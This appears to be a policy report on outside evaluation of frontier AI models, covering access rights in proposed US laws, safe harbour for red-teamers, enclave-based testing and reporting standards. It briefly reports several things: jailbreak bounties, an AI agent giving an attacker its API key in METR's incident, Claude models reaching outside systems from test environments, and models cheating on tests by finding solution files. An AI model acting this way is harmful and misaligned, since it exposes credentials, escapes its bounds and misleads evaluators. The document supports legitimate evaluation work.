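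The longer period would matter because an evaluator with 32 working days might have time to adapt a test that proved too easy and run it again. But a federal board's right of access doesn't necessarily help anyone outside the government. If the board kept its results private, the public would know only that it had seen the model.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the growing patchwork of state rules, and warned against legislating hastily. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

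Cruz's worry about concentrated power is serious. An administration that can delay a model could favour a friendly company or punish a critic. A judge could review such decisions, and a right of access is compatible with that review. But a court deciding whether a board acted lawfully still needs somebody to have tested the model.

### What has replaced them

Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing the bill, though he expected Congress to be away until after the midterm elections. Other proposals have since overtaken it. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, released a framework that includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). By 4 December there were three serious frontier AI bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and Warner's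 was not among them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with support from both parties, would embed government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them, which closes a gap in Warner's July bill.
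- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence for each advanced model before release, with independent verification organisations doing the assessments.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent verifiers but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to giving third-party evaluators their own right of access. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July, and Rep. Trahan has since revised it without his formal support. Under the July version, the government would license verifiers, and every very large developer would have to retain one to assess whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low. The verifier would have access to unredacted material, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by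 Section* (2026).

That would give a right of access to whichever verifier holds the job, but it wouldn't guarantee that the verifier keeps the job. A developer that had to retain a licensed verifier couldn't shut out all of them, but it might be able to replace a strict one with a more lenient one when the contract ended. Financial auditing has the same weakness. The regulator could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers to companies, or by requiring companies to explain publicly why they changed verifier. The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by using government staff, but the public then has to trust the government's testers.

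None of these bills is close to producing access. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will probably have to introduce them again. In the meantime, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, though hiring them doesn't determine what they may see.

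### Researchers without a contract

Many people who find flaws in AI models, such as academics, journalists or customers, have no agreement with the developer. They can use the public product, but testing it properly often means asking it for harmful material or trying to defeat its safeguards, which the terms of service may forbid. The developer could close their accounts or, in principle, sue them.

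*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI companies offer researchers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. The legal part is a promise not to sue over good-faith research, and the technical part is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. The technical part is harder to put into practice, because a company's systems can't easily distinguish a researcher who asks about nerve agents from someone who plans to use them. The paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, so that companies wouldn't choose who evaluates them.

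A safe harbour protects people from losing ordinary customer access for the wrong reason, but it doesn't give them any more access than that. This is much less than access to a helpful-only model or the training data, but it is available to far more people, and some of them will think of tests that a handful of contracted evaluators wouldn't. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the company Humane Intelligence, also argued for outside evaluators, saying they can bring more depth, breadth and independence than companies that write their own tests and grade themselves.

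Researchers also need a way to report the flaws they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) borrows from software security to propose a standard form for reporting flaws, a disclosure programme at every developer that covers more than conventional security bugs, and a coordination centre that passes reports on to everyone affected. The centre matters because the same trick often defeats several companies' models, so reporting it to only one company may leave the others exposed, and publishing it straight away exposes them all.

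Developers have adopted parts of this. In 2025, OpenAI offered a reward for prompts that defeated GPT-5's biological safeguards. It chose the participants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements, so their access counts as permission under the five-question test.

The European code goes further for the evaluators it covers after a model's release. Companies that sign it agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model and publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024, except that the company still selects the evaluators,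 and a student who finds a flaw by accident may not be protected.

### Who has to answer a finding

A developer may do nothing about an evaluator's findings, even if the evaluator had excellent access and published everything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, looks at how often companies visibly respond to such findings. Its authors include Stephen Casper, who also led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box access. They collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about a possible safety hazard, using the developers' own safety frameworks to judge what counts as a hazard.

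Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The authors found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of them (86 per cent). A response counted only if the company documented a concrete measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

Because this definition is strict, the 86 per cent shouldn't be taken as the share of findings that companies ignored. A company that fixed a problem quietly would count as not responding, and it may have had a good reason for silence, since describing a repair can tell attackers where to look in other models. Some findings probably never reached the right person at the company, a problem that coordinated disclosure is meant to solve. Others may have concerned models the company was about to retire.

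But in most of these cases, outsiders can't tell whether a developer fixed the problem without announcing it or ignored it. Someone who reads that a model gave dangerous help in a test doesn't know whether its successor still does. Governments didn't make up for this either. According to the paper, policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

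The law seldom requires developers to fix the problems that evaluations find. In Europe, if an evaluation under Article 92 raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and can restrict or withdraw the model. Companies that signed the code must also send the Commission's AI Office any available reports from their outside evaluators, so the office can ask how the companies responded to the findings. None of the instruments in the table requires a developer to respond directly to a third-party evaluator.

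Requiring a developer to respond to an evaluator's recommendations would be much milder than requiring it to adopt them. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but when it addresses one to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to state within a fixed time what it had changed, or why it had changed nothing, with sensitive details going only to the evaluator or a regulator.

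The Belfer paper also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that formal mechanisms for response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make companies' responses more consistent. Verification would need its own right of access, because an evaluator who reported a flaw in one checkpoint can't confirm the fix without testing the next one.

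## Giving access without leaking secrets

Even if evaluators have a legal right of access, developers could reasonably fear that whatever they share will reach a competitor, a criminal or a foreign government. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A company can't take weights back once people have copied them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recount the leak in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank.

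### What can leak, and to whom

| What could leak | Whose secret it is | Who might want it | How an evaluation could leak it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | The developer's | States, criminals, competitors | Someone copies the file, or trains an imitation on the model's answers |
| **Architecture and training methods** | The developer's | Competitors, states | Documents, conversations, clues in the model's outputs |
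| **Test questions and methods** | The evaluator's | The developer | The developer's servers record the questions |
| **Hazardous outputs** | Nobody's, but the public bears the harm | Attackers | Someone steals transcripts, or a key to a version without safeguards |

Someone can imitate a model without breaking in, by querying it many times and training another model to reproduce its answers, a method called distillation. Ordinary-looking access can also leak details of a model's architecture. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that output probabilities can reveal such details, so sharing these probabilities with evaluators makes their scores steadier but carries some risk for the developer.

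An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to estimate the worst case may make it more dangerous than the developer's version. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's testing institute, UK AISI, says that such models need correspondingly stronger protection. Evaluations can also put organisations that have no part in them at risk. For example, Claude models have entered such organisations' systems from test environments.

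### Protection in both directions

Evaluators keep many of their questions private so that developers can't train on them, deliberately or by accident. Bucknall and colleagues use sets to define the resulting conflict. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. If these sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Similarly, P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem is mutual when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M.

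An evaluator may need the model's activations, which the developer wants to keep secret. The developer may need the exact prompt that drew out a dangerous answer so that it can fix the fault, but the evaluator wants to keep that prompt secret so that it can test the next model with it. If only the developer's secrets are protected, the evaluator must either reveal its best questions or not ask them.

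Some of these conflicts shrink once each side states exactly what it needs. An evaluator has to know whether the version it tested is the one on sale, but not what the developer changed between versions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else. (The evaluator would still need some assurance that the developer hadn't put the same label on two different models.)

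An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's API has to send every question to the developer's servers. This is why the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark's organisers tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

UK AISI wants to share enough about its tests for companies to trust the results, without revealing its full method. It also asks for non-logging guarantees, which are promises that the developer won't record an evaluator's queries. These promises are easy to make and may well work. Google's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and zero-logging arrangements have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. But evaluators can't check whether a company keeps its promise, and the company could break it by accident, for instance if a debugging tool saved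 the queries and another team later collected old files for training.

Non-logging also conflicts with ordinary security practice. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions as one protection against model theft. One compromise is for the developer to count each evaluator's queries without storing their content. That would expose a thief who was extracting answers in bulk, though it would miss one who asked a few well-chosen questions.

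### METR's codenames and its two near misses

METR assigns information to six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. The level appears at the start of document and channel names, so staff don't have to remember it. Each non-public model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff refer to its developer as "playful-panda lab", even with colleagues who know which company it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can generate or read the model's outputs, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code.

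New METR staff practise handling awkward questions in mock interviews. METR's policy also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as meeting titles on the screens outside rooms, or bets on public prediction markets. Staff shouldn't even confirm that METR *lacks* access to a model, because if they always said so when it was true, a refusal to comment would reveal that METR had access.

These habits protect developers well, but outsiders can't tell which evaluations are under way or whether a company has turned METR down.

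On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was meant to require a Google login. A flaw in the app, which the researcher had built largely by prompting an AI, silently disabled the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, which the agent provided. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models.

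METR was slow to notice the theft because it often runs very large tests and was used to seeing spurious error messages. The developer had also given it the credits for free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it and had no way to set a spending limit on the key. The compromise described above, counting queries without reading them, could have caught the theft early if someone had watched the count.

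In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers scanned its public services, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that would have let someone read unpublished evaluation data. The database behind the viewer was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but it included some data from sensitive ones by mistake. METR took the viewer down along with almost all its other public services, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher eventually reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or read anything private.

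METR's internal barriers worked in March because the researcher had no access to anything sensitive and the stolen key gave access only to public models. They failed in May because they relied on somebody having put the data in the right place. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and added spending alerts where it can. Neither incident exposed any weights. Still, a developer could fairly conclude from METR's account that evaluators are attractive targets with far smaller security teams than its own, and that it should send them only what they need to hold.

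### Matching protection to the kind of access

The RUSI framework is an attempt to make such judgements less ad hoc. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, with support from Google. They list seven risks:

- theft of the model, including by distillation
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- manipulation of the model, for instance by planting a backdoor
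- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that persists after the evaluation ends

They treat weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without that access.

| Kind of access | Risks rated high |
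|---|---|
| **Queries and outputs** | Bypassing safeguards |
| **Reading the model's internals** | Theft, accidental exposure |
| **Altering the model's internals** | Manipulation, bypassing safeguards, weaponisation, persistent access |
| **Training data** | Reconstruction of capabilities, accidental exposure |
| **Evaluation data and results** | Accidental exposure |
| **Computing infrastructure** | Stolen credentials, persistent access |

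For each risk, the framework proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls. The developer is responsible for the technical ones, such as passwords that expire automatically. Most of the others are shared, including staff vetting, security training and a duty to report breaches. Several controls take little effort, such as setting an expiry date on a former evaluator's account, which requires no new cryptography.

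Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and many of their examples come from outside third-party evaluation. The matrix also puts reading activations in the same row as reading weights. Receiving a few activations through an interface does not give an evaluator the model, as copying the weights would, so a company could cite the "high" rating for theft to refuse a much safer request. The seven risks also omit the possibility that the developer learns the evaluator's questions, so a company that followed the framework would protect itself and the public but might not protect the test.

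### A sealed machine

A more ambitious approach lets evaluators run tests on a model they can't copy, using questions the developer can't read. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call the evaluator's side of this "de facto white-box" access, meaning that the evaluator can run the analyses white-box access permits but can't copy the parameters. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (ICML 2026) proposes a design that combines confidential computing, a standard interface to the model's internals, and a controlled exit for results.

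Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory while the computer works on it, so even the company operating the machine can't read it. The protected area is called an enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties who don't trust each other can use one. An evaluation that added the interface and exit from the ICML design would go as follows.

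1. The enclave starts, and the chip creates a temporary key that encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The key never leaves the hardware and disappears when the enclave stops.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the fingerprints using a secret that the manufacturer built into it. This signed statement is an attestation. If anyone changes a line of the software, the fingerprint changes too.
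3. The developer and the evaluator each check the fingerprints against the software they agreed to run. If they match, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the tests, both over encrypted connections.
4. The tests reach the model through the interface, which returns analytical signals but never the raw parameters. A signal might be a probe's score, or the change in an answer after the evaluator alters some activations.
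5. The results leave through an exit that limits and checks what goes out. The enclave then shuts down.

A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows what software it stands for. Ideally the software is public and anyone can rebuild it exactly, so an evaluator can compute the expected fingerprint independently. But each side may have code it wants to hide. Trask and colleagues let a party hide parts of its code if the enclave can confirm that those parts use only approved operations that can't send data anywhere, such as adding two arrays of numbers.

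These protections hold only if the chip's built-in secrets stay secret, the manufacturer doesn't collude with the company that runs the machine, and none of the approved software has a flaw that lets data out. Both parties also have to trust Intel or AMD for the lowest layers of software, which are closed. Finally, the signals that the interface returns must not be enough to rebuild the model. Encryption can't settle whether they are, because that is a question about machine learning.

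The ICML paper includes a formal threat model, which specifies what attackers can do, and an analysis of the remaining risks. It also describes three ways to set up such a facility, each distributing trust differently among the parties. It concludes that the confidential computing is ready for production use, while the interface is still a concrete design. The security of the whole facility therefore depends on a component that has yet to be built and tested.

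Besides protecting secrets, attestation can tie a result to a particular set of weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing attested results in a public registry, so that users can check whether the model they are talking to is one that passed. For this to work, the company's public service would also need to produce attestations, because the registry alone would prove only that some model had passed.

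### Trials with real developers

In an early trial with Anthropic and UK AISI, the nonprofit OpenMined put GPT-2 and a set of biology questions in an enclave, and the evaluation ran in under two hours. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) explains that both the model and the questions were already public. The trial showed that a company and a government body could each approve or refuse every computation, but it put neither side's secrets at risk.

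Google's pilot, announced on 27 August 2026, involved real secrets on both sides. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model, in an enclave on Google's cloud. The prompts belonged to MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Isaac and colleagues say that Google couldn't see the prompts.

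Trask and colleagues qualify that last claim. Rewriting the model's software to use only public components would have been too much work, so AVERI had to accept some Google code that outsiders couldn't inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly. Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud, also signed and verified the attestation through its own services. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud operator colludes with the chip's manufacturer, but Google's hidden code could in principle have sent the prompts out without the manufacturer's help.

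There is no sign that Google cheated, and the pilot was a real improvement on sending prompts through an API. A forgotten log file is enough to leak a test sent through an API, whereas in the pilot Google would probably have had to cheat on purpose. That should reassure an evaluator worried about accidental contamination, but one who suspects the developer of gaming tests should want an enclave on someone else's cloud, with a verifier the developer doesn't control.

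The pilot also gave evaluators no view of the model's internals. They sent prompts and graded the answers. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried the other half of the problem by attaching tools that read activations to a model inside an enclave. The model, GLM-5.1, has about 744 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that running in the enclave made the work 33 to 38 per cent slower. (Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform.)

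Encryption alone usually slows a model by about 5 to 7 per cent. The graphics chips that run the model compute at full speed inside an enclave, but every exchange with the main processor passes through an encrypted link. Normally the main processor can start a prerecorded sequence of operations with one instruction. The tools that read activations have to interrupt that sequence, so the processor has to issue hundreds of separate instructions for each token, and encryption delays each one. Better tools could interrupt only the layers under study. Even without them, a slowdown of a third would turn a three-day test into a four-day one, which is tolerable if the evaluator has 20 working days.

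### Ten megabytes a day

A controlled exit can make stealing a model's weights very slow by limiting how much data leaves each day. As an invented example, suppose the weights take up one terabyte, enough for a trillion parameters at one byte each, and an evaluator can take out 10 megabytes a day. Taking all the weights would require 100,000 days, or about 274 years. If the evaluator compressed them to a quarter of their size and had nine accomplices with their own allowances, it would still take almost seven years, by which time the model would be long out of date.

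The limit affects honest evaluators too. In a model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, the activations for one token take up 2 megabytes. An evaluator could export all the activations for only five tokens a day, roughly half a sentence. But if the evaluator ran its probe inside the enclave and exported only the scores, at four bytes each, it could export 2.5 million scores a day under the same limit. The limit is therefore practical only if evaluators can run their own analysis code inside the enclave, and the developer will want to inspect that code.

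Distillation is harder to stop this way. Ten megabytes of text is about 2.5 million tokens, and a month of the model's raw reasoning might be quite useful to a competitor. Contracts can forbid training on it, as Hurel and colleagues recommend.

A daily limit on how much data can leave doesn't protect a secret that fits in one sentence. If a developer's most valuable discovery were "Train twice on the hardest tenth of the data, at half the usual rate," it would take up about 70 bytes, and the daily allowance would fit it more than 100,000 times. Lowering the allowance doesn't help, because a limit tight enough to block 70 bytes would also block nearly every finding worth reporting. Some secrets are even smaller, such as the number of layers in a model. If that number is between 1 and 128, seven yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal it. An evaluator who studies activations layer by layer would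 learn it anyway, unless the interface disguised it.

An embedded evaluator can memorize a one-sentence secret and leak it without taking any data out of the enclave. Protecting secrets this short requires measures such as telling evaluators only what they need for their work, binding them by contract and excluding people with ties to competitors. Someone can also read everything that leaves the enclave, but if that person works for the developer, the developer learns the evaluator's methods and can delay bad news. A neutral reviewer would avoid this, provided that both sides trusted the same one.

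### What is difficult and what is merely unwelcome

Several technical problems remain. The largest models run across many machines, so the encryption also has to cover the connections between them. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step, and it looks achievable. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) finds that, with the right settings, the newer Blackwell chips run almost as fast with encryption as without it. Somebody also has to build the interface for closed models and make the enclave's software easy for outsiders to rebuild and check. No technical solution is in sight for the leak of short secrets, but developers already accept the same risk whenever an employee leaves.

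Companies can give evaluators much of the access they lack without any of this. A company can provide raw chains of thought, output probabilities or a helpful-only version through an API, with a key that expires and a promise not to log. This carries risks, especially if someone steals the key to a version without safeguards, but the risks and their remedies are familiar. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place.

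Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, not computing overhead, are now the main bottleneck. Both take expert time, which a company will spend if the evaluation matters enough to it.

Developers can evidently manage the risk that access to model internals poses to trade secrets when they want the result. OpenAI already lets Goodfire analyse its models' internals on Goodfire's own platform. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for keeping both weights and users' data secret inside enclaves. The ICML paper therefore goes too far in stating that model providers won't grant access to internals because of this risk. When a developer refuses an evaluator on security grounds, it is fair to ask which safeguard would change its answer. If the developer can name one, the evaluator knows what to build or buy, and if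 no safeguard would be enough, security probably isn't the real objection.

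## Publishing methods when some details are dangerous

A group that tests whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent will have expert questions about nerve agents, prompts that got past the model's refusals and possibly some dangerous answers. Publishing all of this would help people who want to make a nerve agent as well as readers who want to check the work. If the group publishes only a score, readers who didn't want to rely on the developer's word have to trust the evaluator without seeing its methods.

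Evaluators can decide separately whether to publish the question a test is meant to answer, the procedure, the test items and the raw results, so they seldom have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

### What each part lets a reader check

Readers can judge whether a test is relevant to the evaluator's claim if they know what ability it measures, who might misuse that ability, and which scores would be reassuring or alarming. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with CAISSI, the AI centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Scale wanted to know, among other things, how much a model helps a novice with chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The best models answered about 67 per cent of the questions correctly.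 A reader who hasn't seen any of the questions can still ask whether correct answers would help a novice much, since someone can know a synthesis on paper and still fail in the laboratory.

The procedure includes the model version, the state of its safeguards, the prompts and tools, the number of tries and the scoring method. These details can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI tested its o3 model and the earlier o1 on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems. It asked the models to choose one right answer from a list and reported that both scored 59 per cent, which suggests no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format it recommends, which requires them to identify every right answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) recount the case in *What do model reports say about their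 ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and note that OpenAI's report named the format it used. A careful reader could therefore suspect, without seeing any virology questions, that the easier format had hidden the difference.

Experts can use the test items, meaning the tasks and their answers, to check how hard the tasks are and whether the answer key is right. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors that researchers found in τ-bench, a test of AI customer service agents. The test marked some correct answers as wrong, which made agents look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, almost every agent looked better at predicting its own success.

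The raw results include the score on each question. If one model gets 83 of 100 questions right and another gets 90, the totals differ by about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be luck. But suppose the individual scores show that the second model got everything right that the first did, plus seven more. If the models were equally good, all seven differences would favour the same model only about 1.6 per cent of the time (2 × (½)⁷). Individual scores also help statisticians estimate how difficult each question is, as Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) do with a statistical model for benchmark results.

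Transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did during a test, are raw results too. They can show that a model looked up the answers online or found a solution file left in the test environment, which a reader can't tell from the score alone. NIST advises evaluators to review transcripts for this kind of cheating.

### What the standards ask for

STREAM is the most specific of the main reporting standards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test items) for chemical and biological abilities, and has 28 criteria under six headings.

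| Heading | What a report should state |
|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | The ability and threat in question, the scores that would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability, and a sample item with an answer |
| **Construction and grading** | The number and format of items, how the test's makers wrote and checked the grading criteria, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
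| **Elicitation** | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the techniques used to bring out its ability |
| **Performance** | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| **Baseline** | Who the human comparison group were and how they scored, or why there was none and what replaces it |
| **Interpretation** | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, forecasts for future models, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements |

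Under STREAM, a report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for meeting the criterion completely. The information has to appear in the report itself, so readers don't have to search other papers for it. STREAM grades only the reporting, so an honest account of a bad test can get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe.

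In July 2026, the testing institutes of nine countries and the European Union completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, their first joint guidance for third-party evaluators, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It covers the use of existing tests that are graded by software. Under the guidance, evaluators should record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, and whether the safeguards were on. They should also keep full logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions, along with the model version and the exact version of the test code.

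The network also wants evaluators to divide the test items into three sets: a handful for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score only. Otherwise they might tune their prompts to the questions they report on. Using fewer items for the final score makes it less precise. If only 25 of 100 items remain and the model gets 60 per cent of them right, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. The network notes that these percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more.

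Most of this guidance covers what evaluators should document and retain. Much less of it covers what they should report, which is mainly their objectives, the uncertainty in their results, how much reasoning the model could do, and any sign in the model's text that it recognised the test. An evaluator could follow nearly all of the guidance and still publish little more than a score with error bars.

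In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should document what they want to measure and how they will use the results, quantify uncertainty, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. The draft recommends that they "consider" reporting results for individual items and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

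The three documents agree that evaluators should state the purpose of a test, record its settings and quantify uncertainty, but leave publication of the raw results largely optional. STREAM has no criterion for transcripts or item scores, and the network asks evaluators to keep logs but doesn't ask them to publish the logs. The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating the safety of AI agents. They are right that a final score leaves out a lot. In the customer service tests, for example, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. But a transcript of a successful bioweapons test shouldn't be public, so the requirement would have to allow release only to a few trusted reviewers in such cases.

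STREAM's checklist also has no criterion for who the evaluators are. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of existing evaluation reports, found that most leave out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. And none of the three documents fully covers uplift studies, which compare people who use a model with people who don't. NIST began to fill that gap on 24 November with a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

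Some of this could reasonably stay flexible. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a broader standard, avoids prescribing particular methods because the field is changing too fast. But basic facts about a test, such as how many questions it had and how many times the evaluator ran it, don't depend on which methods are popular.

### How three published reports scored

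Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to developers' own reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so the reports were compared against a total of 23. Sixteen of these were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of the 16 were fully met for at least one test. None of the reports met the other seven.

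Reports on individual tests did worse. OpenAI's account of a test on laboratory protocols at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, but its account of another biology test met only 8 of 22. The best account of any test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google's met 5 of 19.

Google compared Gemini's scores with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On one test, the experts had answered in a harder format than Gemini. Google could have included these comparisons without disclosing anything dangerous, since the expert scores were already public.

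Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a sequence of steps, which strongly affects how alarming a high score would be.

No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Secrecy might explain the first two omissions, but it is a weaker excuse for the third, because a company can usually say "we would have rated the risk higher if the model had beaten experts on four of these six tests" without revealing the questions.

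These results are no longer a guide to current practice. The companies published their reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has generally become more detailed over time. All three graders had helped write STREAM, so they were using their own rubric, though they invited the companies to dispute their judgements. They chose these reports partly because the reports were among the most detailed. Some other companies had published too little to assess.

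### What the reasons for secrecy justify

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that what evaluators should disclose was among the questions the international network had left open in February. The Canadian AI Safety Institute took it up in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an essay published by ISED, a Canadian ministry. The institute's default is to maximise transparency. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose a test's purpose, method, model settings and limitations, along with any conflicts of interest. They should decide which details to withhold based on whether the reader is a member of the public, a trusted body such as a government institute, or the developer who has to fix the problem.

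Evaluators have three main reasons for withholding details: information hazards, contamination, and developers tuning their models to a known test. Each reason justifies withholding different details.

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm. It can justify withholding test items, correct answers and transcripts, but it rarely justifies withholding the whole method. For example, an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a test had 48 questions on laboratory virology, that two virologists graded the answers and that the model had three tries at each question.

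Tests of safeguards are an exception because their procedure includes the prompts that defeat a filter, which are themselves dangerous. The Canadian essay compares full publication of such tests to handing the public an "adversarial playbook". Evaluators can still publish how long the testers worked, their skills and their success rate, and send the prompts to the developer.

The Canadian advice for public reports goes further, telling evaluators to withhold every feature of the metrics, protocol and test items that could help a malicious actor. Taken literally, this could cover almost any detail. A better test is whether publishing a detail would give capable attackers something they couldn't easily find elsewhere.

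The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is more cautious than the Canadian default, which favours publication in doubtful cases. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information into what companies should tell the public, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard (drawing attackers' attention to something they might have overlooked), so the rule favours secrecy when there is doubt.

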